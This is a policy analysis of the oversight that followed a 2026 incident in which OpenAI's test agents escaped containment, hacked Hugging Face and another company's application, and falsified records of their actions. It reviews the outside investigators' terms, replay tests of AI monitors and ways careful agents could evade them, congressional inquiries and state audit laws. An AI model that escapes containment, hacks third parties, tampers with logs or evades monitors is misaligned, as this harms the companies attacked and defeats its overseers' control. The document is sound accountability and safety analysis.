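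On 5 July, after a server failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the gaps it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. New agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board at the time. The New York Times has separately reported that staff had given earlier warnings about monitoring.

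OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed and failed to act on several of them. OpenAI's self-assessment was useful because the company could have published a much more flattering account.

But nobody outside OpenAI has checked that part of its account. OpenAI didn't explain why the on-call staff let the June test continue, whether anyone objected, or what became of the May observation. The answers would be in messages and employees' memories. The outside investigators were on site for six days and had agreed not to examine the company's response.

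### What OpenAI could remove

Under the August terms, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work and say publicly whether the redactions hid anything important. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it.

A statement like that gives readers some protection, because someone who has seen the missing material tells them whether it matters. If a company removed a crucial finding, the assessor could decline to give the assurance, and readers would notice.

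Some of the noted redactions were substantial. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how the main model was trained and used, which might have helped outsiders work out why it behaved as it did. OpenAI said it was protecting intellectual property.

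These terms were still better than METR's in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR (2026) disclosed at the time that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the whole post. Approval rights let a company object to conclusions, which is a broader power, at least on paper, than redacting secrets.

In August OpenAI also commented on the draft's content, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Few assessors are so candid, but the admission is troubling. METR took no fee from OpenAI, so the pressure came from its need for future access.

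On the web forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. Common Dreams quoted two outside experts, Arnold and Llerena, as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

### Five terms that decide independence

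An assessor that relies on a developer's fees has a reason to please it. METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such work, although it accepts free use of the developer's models. In the Hugging Face inquiry, this was worth roughly $400,000, and METR used it for the analysis itself. METR can afford this policy because it has other funders. In August it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

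If a company picks the questions that suit it, an assessor can answer them all accurately and still mislead the public. The Hugging Face inquiry included good questions about the agents but none about management.

**Access to staff.** Documents rarely record why someone dropped an objection, so an assessor needs to choose whom to interview and speak with them without their managers listening. OpenAI's November terms for Apollo Research don't meet this standard because they include a list of approved employees.

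Before an assessor publishes its report, the company has a good case for removing trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but no comparable case for a right to approve the conclusions. The assessor should at least be able to tell readers when it disagrees with a redaction.

If a company can end an assessor's access at any time, the assessor risks losing it whenever it writes a harsh draft. A fixed term would help, as would a right to finish and publish work already under way.

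### Anthropic and OpenAI compared

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR "employee-like access", as expected after the previous month's promises of embedded assessors. It told its staff not to share model architectures with METR.

Anthropic has a commercial reason for that exception, and assessors can be hacked too. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the exception also covers information that matters for safety, such as whether a new design would make a model's reasoning unreadable. Without that information, METR could still test how well a model's visible reasoning matched its behaviour, but it would find it harder to warn about a design before Anthropic had built it.

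METR already had a long working relationship with Anthropic. For a 2025 review, METR received unredacted internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities.

OpenAI allowed a similar exercise. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaving agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from its pilot at OpenAI. OpenAI signed a longer-term agreement with METR in November.

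| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, under METR's standard policy | None, but free use of models in the Hugging Face inquiry |
| Questions | METR's published reviews mostly assess sections of risk reports that Anthropic wrote | OpenAI set the dates of the Hugging Face inquiry and agreed to its questions |
| Records | "Employee-like access" since October, except for model architectures | Data supplied on request in the Hugging Face inquiry |
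| Staff | Interviews with key employees in 2025, and probably more since October | Nine researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry |
| Publication | METR has published several critical reviews. The October terms on redaction are not publicly known. | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could comment on the redactions |
| Ending it | Apparently at the company's discretion | Apparently at the company's discretion |

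Both companies also took part in a pilot assessment with Google and Meta early in the year. METR gave the same assurance about redactions for all four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Anthropic's arrangement seems to give better access, because someone with an employee's view can come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI's is better documented, since the public can see how its terms worked during a real failure. AI Safety Newsletter reported that Anthropic's agents have also hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure environments. Anthropic's agreement should be judged by whether METR can investigate the next such incident, including how managers responded, and publish its findings.

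### Would the new monitors have caught it?

OpenAI wrote in its August report that the monitoring system it had since deployed, if running in July, would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the breach. In October the company said that new monitors, run on old data, had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

In a replay, engineers feed stored transcripts to a monitor in the order the agents produced them. The monitor is usually another AI model that reads each agent's reasoning and actions and scores how suspicious they look. The engineers then measure the time between the breach and the first score high enough to page someone.

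A good result shows that the monitor can recognise this behaviour in these records. This is useful because OpenAI had previously focused such monitoring on staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests like this one. The result is also plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

The amount of warning depends on what counts as the breach. By OpenAI's chronology, agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and first ran commands there more than 11 hours later. Thirty hours before the earlier time is late on 9 July. By then, agents had been reaching the internet for nearly two days and had broken into an application run by another company's customer. An alert then could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but it would have come too late to keep the agents contained. OpenAI gave the 30-hour figure as a minimum,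 so the first alert may have been earlier.

Checking a claim measured in hours also requires reliable timestamps. The transcripts that OpenAI gave the outside investigators had no times for individual actions, and the company said it could not reconstruct the times with the time and computing power available. It supplied exact times for 20 actions, which the investigators used to check their estimates for the rest. OpenAI may have better data now, but an outsider would want to see it.

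Hindsight is a bigger problem, because OpenAI expanded its monitoring after studying this incident. It acknowledged that hindsight had improved its retrospective searches for such behaviour. If engineers adjusted a monitor until it caught July's agents, its success on July's transcripts is weak evidence that it would catch the next incident, when agents may behave differently.

The replay figure doesn't include false alarms either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. A monitor that checked 20,000 agents a day and wrongly flagged one in 200 would page staff 100 times a day for nothing, and they would soon stop taking the pages seriously. A replay can measure the false alarm rate only if it includes the agents that did nothing wrong.

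Even a perfect alert only helps if someone acts on it. On 27 June a security tool worked and responders found the cause, but the test continued. OpenAI has since told its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule might have changed the outcome more than any monitor, but a replay can't show whether tired staff would follow it at the weekend if that meant halting an expensive experiment.

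To confirm the claim, an outsider would need:

- the exact version of the monitor, and the date when engineers stopped adjusting it
- all transcripts from the period, including those of well-behaved agents, with reliable times
- every alert that the monitor raised, and the score that triggers a page
- transcripts of other incidents that nobody had used to build or adjust it
- records of how staff responded to real alerts, or the results of an unannounced drill

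The three-week exercise that METR reported in October was the closest thing to an independent test. Its testers were trying to evade detection, while July's agents made little effort to hide from people, so the vulnerabilities it found don't contradict the replay. But they suggest that a system able to catch July's agents might miss more careful ones.

The agents in July also tampered with the record of their actions, but they showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would probably have caught them anyway. That safeguard weakens if developers adopt designs whose reasoning people cannot read.

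### Staff who move between assessors and developers

Greenblatt went from outside advocate to investigator to METR employee within months, and METR's Beth Barnes once worked at OpenAI. People also move to OpenAI from outside organizations. Korbak previously worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research.

The field could hardly work without such moves. Few people can interpret a million-token transcript of an AI agent's hacking attempt, and most of them learned how at a developer or an assessor. Former insiders also know which records exist and can tell when an answer is evasive.

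But an assessor who hopes to work for a developer may soften a finding, and one who used to work there may still own its shares or owe it confidentiality. Friendships make it easier to share information informally, which is roughly what OpenAI suspected its researchers of doing with Greenblatt. OpenAI's managers might also reasonably have wondered whether someone campaigning against a design they were using would be a neutral investigator.

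Readers should know that Cotra, one of the investigators, has strong opinions about AI risk, though such opinions don't disqualify her. In a personal essay published separately from the joint report, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

Financial auditing deals with similar conflicts partly through cooling-off periods, during which an auditor may not take certain senior jobs at a client. A strict version would be difficult here because so few people are qualified. Disclosure would be easier, and each published assessment could list its authors' past employment at the developer, any shares they hold in it and any job talks under way. Wijk and colleagues disclosed part of this by naming themselves and their employers and explaining Greenblatt's contract.

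## What legislators and regulators asked, and what they were told

From August 2026, members of Congress asked how OpenAI's managers had responded to the Hugging Face breach, a question METR and Redwood's investigators had agreed not to examine. Most belonged to the minority party and could only write letters, and OpenAI faced no penalty for answering them only in part. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents, but they don't have to publish what they receive.

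### From a letter to a court order

| Tool | Who can use it | If the company answers only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member of Congress | Nothing happens, apart from bad publicity. |
| Hearing by invitation | A committee or subcommittee chair, who belongs to the majority party | Members can press the witness in public. The company can also decline to send one. |
| Committee subpoena | The chair alone or the committee by vote, depending on its rules | The committee can negotiate, or begin contempt proceedings. |
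| Contempt | The full House or Senate | Prosecutors may bring charges, or a judge may order the company to comply. |
| Regulator's compulsory demand | An agency or attorney general, within the laws it enforces | The regulator can ask a judge to enforce the demand, and can later sue over what it finds. |

In May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Sam Altman to ask for documents and a briefing about conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers. Comer (2026) reminded him that the committee may investigate "any matter" at "any time". OpenAI didn't have to comply, but a letter from a committee chairman carries more weight because he can follow a poor answer with a subpoena.

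Lying to a committee during an investigation is a crime, even in an unsworn letter. The law is less clear about replies to members acting on their own, and leaving something out of a voluntary reply is rarely a crime.

A congressional committee with a subpoena can also reject reasons for withholding a document that a court would accept, such as attorney-client privilege or a confidentiality agreement, though it often negotiates. It needs a legislative purpose, because Congress may investigate to make laws but not simply to punish a company.

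Contempt proceedings are slow but can work. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website that it suspected of profiting from sex trafficking. Backpage withheld most of the documents. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court, and in August a judge ordered the company to comply. In January 2017 the subcommittee used the documents to show that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime. Even with the Senate's unanimous vote, 15 months passed between the subpoena and the findings.

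### Casar's first letter

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote to Altman on 10 August with Doris Matsui of California and 27 other House members. They asked OpenAI to release the logs of the incident and answer 23 numbered questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

Some questions, such as when the agents reached the internet and which models took part, had simple factual answers. Others concerned management: whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident might happen, which earlier tests had run with monitoring systems disconnected (as Reuters had reported), and who had classified the models under the Preparedness Framework, at what level and on what date.

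On the same day, Casar wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies, according to his office's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). He also asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Johnson had described a "light touch" approach to AI after meeting Altman in June, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Democrats, who were in the minority, could not call a hearing without Johnson or one of his committee chairs.

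OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, and did not send the logs. It mostly referred the lawmakers to material that was already public: a conference talk, a blog post, METR and Redwood's inquiry, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. It also described its previously announced work on automatically shutting down misbehaving AI systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026).

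Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient on 2 September and set a new deadline of 15 September. He listed nine matters that OpenAI had not addressed, including these:

- How often had its models reached the internet without permission? OpenAI mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote but did not describe or count them.
- What had happened in the tests where monitoring was reportedly disconnected?
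- How had OpenAI classified the models under its own framework, and were the required safeguards in place before the test began?
- Where had the stolen credentials and data gone?
- Had OpenAI told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident?

OpenAI could fairly answer some of the August questions by citing its own report, which contained a detailed and often embarrassing chronology. It also had good reasons not to publish the logs, since records of a successful hacking operation may contain working attack methods, unfixed flaws, and other companies' data. Casar had asked for public release, so a confidential copy would not have satisfied him. He also wanted OpenAI to commit to safeguards that would guarantee the incident could not happen again, which no developer could honestly do.

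By contrast, OpenAI could have answered the classification question in a few lines without revealing how a model works, and the answer would have shown whether the company followed its own safety rules.

In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), Casar also complained that Anthropic had failed to answer most of his questions fully. He particularly wanted to know how often models used inside the company had acted outside their permitted boundaries over the past year, and whether Anthropic had told anyone.

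### The warnings missing from OpenAI's reply

Casar wrote again on 29 October, this time with a group of twenty House Democrats. They asked 11 sets of questions and wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the breach, and that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned it.

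The lawmakers learned of the warnings from a newspaper, although question 6 of the first letter had asked whether anyone had warned the company that it was "at risk of such an incident". OpenAI would have to read that question very narrowly to argue that a complaint about monitoring didn't count because it didn't predict that agents would hack another company, especially since the lawmakers had also asked how OpenAI monitored the agents.

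The omission had no legal consequence because the reply was voluntary. If a committee had subpoenaed every message in which staff raised concerns about monitoring, OpenAI would have had to hand over those messages, and deliberately withholding any could have led to contempt proceedings or an obstruction charge.

Much of the October letter concerned the three fired safety researchers. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep the company's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

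Casar had taken a side before he sent the October letter. When the dismissals became public, he said it "looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand transparency from OpenAI, Common Dreams reported. The letter was a little more careful, calling the three people dismissed "apparent whistleblowers". A company has less reason to volunteer details when it expects a hostile reader, though OpenAI could also have used the letter as a chance to show that its critics were wrong.

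No reply from OpenAI appears to be public. The company signed its agreements with outside assessors three days after the deadline, which partly meets the request for independent oversight but leaves all the questions about the dismissals unanswered.

### What a voluntary letter cannot settle

A letter is a good way to ask about dates, model names and published policies, because a false answer would be easy to expose, but it works badly where only the company has the evidence.

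Casar asked whether OpenAI had found every unauthorised action its agents took. Nobody can check the answer without searching the company's records, and OpenAI's public account had already proved incomplete. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asked OpenAI for a list of all such sites, though the company could list only those it had found.

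A committee needs messages and witnesses to establish what managers knew. Executives may remember an employee's warning as routine while the employee remembers it as urgent, and a lawyer drafting the company's reply will probably choose the executives' version. A committee could compare the original messages and question each person separately under oath. It would need the same evidence to establish why OpenAI fired the researchers, because a letter would most likely produce another statement that they had broken the rules.

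Blumenthal asked about the role of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which nobody else had raised. He asked when it learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. These were probably the most useful questions in any of the letters, because the committee exists to check management and its minutes should contain the answers. But he signed the letter alone, and OpenAI had no duty to show him the minutes.

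Lawmakers also cannot enforce a promise made in reply to a letter. Even if Altman wrote that OpenAI would never fire anyone for sharing safety information, an employee fired for doing so would still have to rely on her contract or on whistleblower law.

### Senator Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was in a stronger position than Casar because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. He opened an investigation on 9 September and directed OpenAI to answer 16 questions and supply documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

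Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. In his letter, he also complained about the limits of the outside inquiry and about OpenAI's redactions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

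Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, a day before OpenAI's documents were due. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that AI agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents and how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Krishnan did not mention any witness from OpenAI.

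The hearing added few new facts about the breach because METR had already published its findings. Hawley used it mainly to argue for a law. He wanted developers to be liable for harm caused by agents they had designed recklessly, and he wanted prosecutors to be able to charge a company that knows its agents can commit crimes and fails to build reasonable safeguards. He also opposed the antitrust exemption some AI executives wanted so they could cooperate on safety, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have since proposed a liability bill.

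Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) dismissed the investigation as a mild concession to public opposition and predicted that OpenAI would probably not comply in full. The magazine disclosed that its publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. The article's scepticism looks reasonable so far, since no documents from the investigation appear to have become public. But Hawley got a hearing within three weeks, which Casar could not do.

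### Regulators and foreign authorities

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. A senior official told Reuters that the agency wanted to uncover the dangers their technology might pose to consumers. Reuters called the investigation the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents, in a report CNA published as *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

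The agency can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It could use one to obtain the documents that OpenAI refused to give Casar if they bear on an unfair or deceptive business practice. Promising customers one level of safety and delivering another might qualify. A researcher's dismissal would be harder to fit into that category, unless it helped show that the company had concealed a danger.

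The FTC has not published any findings, and it normally keeps what it collects confidential. But it can share the material with a congressional committee, so a committee that wanted OpenAI's records might get some of them from the FTC without subpoenaing the company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued his own investigative subpoena to OpenAI around 1 October. OpenAI's spokesman said the company looked forward to providing information to Bonta's office, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* noted that the subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation. However, California sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after the subpoena.

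That lawsuit may produce more answers to Casar's questions than any letter will. In a civil case, the state can request internal messages and question executives under oath, and a judge can penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence. Much of that evidence could still stay private if the company settles early or persuades the judge to seal documents. Elsewhere, Iowa's attorney general leads a group of 15 that has asked OpenAI for information, and Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless third parties oversee it.

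The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that supply incomplete or misleading answers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a model off the European market. But OpenAI says that an internal model it never released drove most of the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web pointed out that how far the act applies to such a model is unsettled, and the AI Office does not disclose whether it has used its powers.

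An Australian parliamentary hearing discussed a breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and documents, but they would struggle to enforce a summons against an executive in San Francisco. Australian law makes it an offence to punish someone for giving evidence to Parliament, so the committees can offer local employees a protection that most of the American inquiries cannot.

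### Former staff as witnesses

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, announced his resignation on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. He accused them of playing with people's lives, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report that drew on AFP and Le Figaro. KJZZ reported that the Hugging Face breach had contributed to his decision.

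Coxon's comparison is valuable because few people have seen both companies from the inside, and he criticised both, including the one he had chosen. But it is a judgement about priorities, which outsiders can't verify without knowing which decisions he had in mind. His post got lawmakers' attention, and Scripps News linked the senators' demands that week partly to his resignation. Another researcher, David Robinson, left OpenAI around the start of October and criticised its attitude to risk.

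The New York City Council held a hearing with former AI company staff. A hearing can turn a former employee's accusation into evidence, because members can ask the witness for dates, names and examples, and then put the answers to the company. The council's committees can subpoena witnesses, but a former employee who wants to talk doesn't need a subpoena. Unlike a post on X, a local hearing gives them a public record and follow-up questions.

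A subpoena can also help a willing witness. Former employees bound by confidentiality may hesitate to volunteer information, but a subpoena lets them say that Congress ordered them to testify. Lawyers call this a friendly subpoena. The three fired researchers might want one so they could answer OpenAI's accusations without appearing to leak anything.

### What the Democratic majorities can do from January

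Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, they will take over the committees and their subpoena power. According to Lau and colleagues, Senator Ed Markey joked that forests would be needed for all the paper.

Casar and his co-signatories will then belong to the majority, but most of them still won't be able to subpoena anyone, so they will need a committee chair who shares their interest. With that chair's support, they could demand the staff warnings about monitoring, the minutes of the board's safety committee and the file on the three researchers. They could also resend the October questions on the committee's letterhead, and OpenAI would know that a subpoena might follow.

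OpenAI is unlikely to be their only priority. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) have been collecting lawmakers' promises to investigate technology companies in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, and many of the late November entries concern Nvidia. But Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' plans include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

Donald Trump remains president, so his Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute a company for contempt. The House or Senate could go to court without him, but a House subpoena would lapse when the Congress that issued it ends in January 2029. A company that contests every step could use up much of that time. Trump could also veto any law that resulted. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), bipartisan interest will probably create some openings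 for legislation, but the scope and timing of new laws are uncertain.

### The dispute over a select committee

Several congressional committees can claim jurisdiction over AI. The breach alone concerns the homeland security, commerce and general oversight committees, and a company could receive overlapping demands from all of them. A select committee, which Congress creates for a particular subject, could combine their work and hire staff who can read technical logs.

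Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, which would have members from both chambers. Chuck Schumer, who beat him in the contest for party leader on 1 December, has not said whether he supports one.

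Committee leaders object partly to protect their jurisdiction, but their objections have some basis. The standing committees already oversee the relevant agencies and can write bills, whereas a new panel would spend its first months hiring staff. It would also have only the powers the House gave it. The House created a select committee on the climate crisis in 2019 without its own subpoena power, and an AI panel with the same limit could do little more than Casar has done. A select committee with subpoena power and experienced technical staff would be better than five competing investigations, but if it lacked subpoena power, the standing committees should keep the work.

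House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by two Democrats and a Republican. They want it to assess incidents quickly using members' contacts in industry and intelligence. A caucus can't compel anyone to cooperate, so, like a letter, it will depend on voluntary cooperation.

### Closed briefings or public hearings

Companies usually prefer to brief legislators in private, sometimes with good reason. The House members who wrote in August asked how many unknown software flaws OpenAI's models had found and whether anyone had fixed them. Answering on live television could help attackers. A committee asking how Astra's design affects the monitoring of its reasoning would need information that includes trade secrets. If a member repeated those secrets at a hearing, OpenAI could not sue the member, because the Constitution protects what members say in Congress.

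Witnesses may also be more candid in private. An executive may admit that nobody understood an alert, and an employee can describe a manager's behaviour without colleagues watching. Congressional staff can question a witness in private for a whole day, whereas House members normally get five minutes each at a public hearing and often use much of it to make speeches.

The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on 3 August, according to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026). The Democrat, Delia Ramirez, also co-led Rep. Casar's call for open hearings a week later, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). In the autumn, two other senior Democrats asked the White House for a closed briefing on Trump's use of AI chatbots, FedScoop's *Trump’s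 AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reported.

In 2023 Senator Schumer organised the best-known closed process on AI, nine private "AI Insight Forums" where senators met technology executives and others without the press or public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record, so nobody outside could test the executives' claims. They also partly blame the secrecy for the failure of several AI bills. That argument is weak, because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and Congress has let plenty of bills die after public hearings. The missing record is a much stronger reason for caution about closed meetings.

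A private briefing would also do little to help the three fired researchers. OpenAI could repeat its accusations to members of Congress, and the researchers might never learn what it said or get a chance to reply.

Legislators can question a company both in private and in public. In November, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said a transcribed interview with Nvidia's chief executive was critical but "should not replace a public hearing". In OpenAI's case, a committee could hear about model designs and unrepaired flaws in private, and question executives in public about who received warnings and why tests continued. It could then publish the private transcripts after removing real secrets, though the committee, not OpenAI, should decide what counts as a secret.

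## Laws and agreements that provide for outside audits

Congress and state prosecutors usually ask about a company's safety practices after something has gone wrong. An annual audit makes the company open its records every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Outside reviews of frontier developers have mostly been voluntary, but from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor. It is the first state to do so, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

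### What the Illinois auditor will examine

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act requires an auditor only for a "large frontier developer", which, as in California's SB 53, is one that has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would almost certainly qualify, but a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and little revenue would not.

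From 1 January 2028 these companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company handles ten matters, including setting capability thresholds, securing unreleased model weights, responding to serious incidents and managing the risks of using its own models internally. The act lets each company decide most of the substance. For instance, a developer must define its thresholds but can choose where to set them.

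The auditor checks whether the company has met the duties in that part of the act. The company must follow its framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about its compliance. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them.

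The audit must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. This may be the most revealing part. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive can approve a release without waiting for the company's Safety Advisory Group. An auditor could find out how often that has happened and who objected.

The audit does not cover the act's sections on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers. An auditor might hear about a researcher's dismissal while studying internal controls, but would have no duty to decide whether it was retaliation.

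### Who picks the auditor and who sees the report

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The two may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But the act doesn't require a licence or stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so readers could at least see whether any of them used to work for the developer.

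The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the act. METR and Redwood's investigators had no such right when they examined the Hugging Face breach, and had to negotiate for more transcripts. But the act mentions only materials, not staff, so a company could resist interviews. It can also require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. Such rules would probably have caused the Hugging Face investigators to miss much of what they found, because they relied on AI agents to read most of their transcripts.

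Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The company redacts the report itself. It may remove what it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why. Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation. The act doesn't give the auditor the right to warn the public that a redaction hides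 something important, a right METR and Redwood had in August.

### What follows a bad report

The company doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and the act gives no official the power to halt a model. But it is a violation for the company not to follow its own framework, and a critical audit report would give the attorney general evidence of that. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

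The same limits apply to a company that refuses to hire an auditor. The penalty might well cost less than the audit, though the company would have to explain its refusal to its customers and other regulators.

Private citizens can't sue under the act. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators added that rule late, along with clearer auditor qualifications and protections for proprietary information that Anthropic and others had asked for. The act keeps other legal remedies in place, so someone harmed by a model could probably still use a critical audit report as evidence in a negligence case.

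### California and New York

Of the three states' laws, only Illinois's requires an audit, but the laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

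Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

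Illinois uses almost the same narrow definition of an incident as California. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so the only clause that could have required OpenAI to report it is the one on models that deceive their developer. Some agents falsified records of their actions, so one could argue that the clause applies. It is odd that a law on frontier AI safety leaves any doubt about whether a company must report such an incident.

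New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026 it closely resembles SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, as Illinois does, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

California enacted two laws about auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). They could charge market rates, but not fees that depended on their findings. No developer has to hire one. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but isn't conclusive,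 which gives companies a modest reason to volunteer for one.

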